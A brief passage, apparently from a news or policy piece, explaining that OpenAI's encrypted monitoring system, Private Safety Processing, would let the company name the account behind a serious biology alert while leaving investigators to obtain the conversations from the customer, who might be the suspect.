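The police also need evidence they can read. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's encrypted monitoring system, the company could tell investigators which customer's account had triggered a serious biology alert, but investigators would have to get the conversations from the customer, who might be the suspect.
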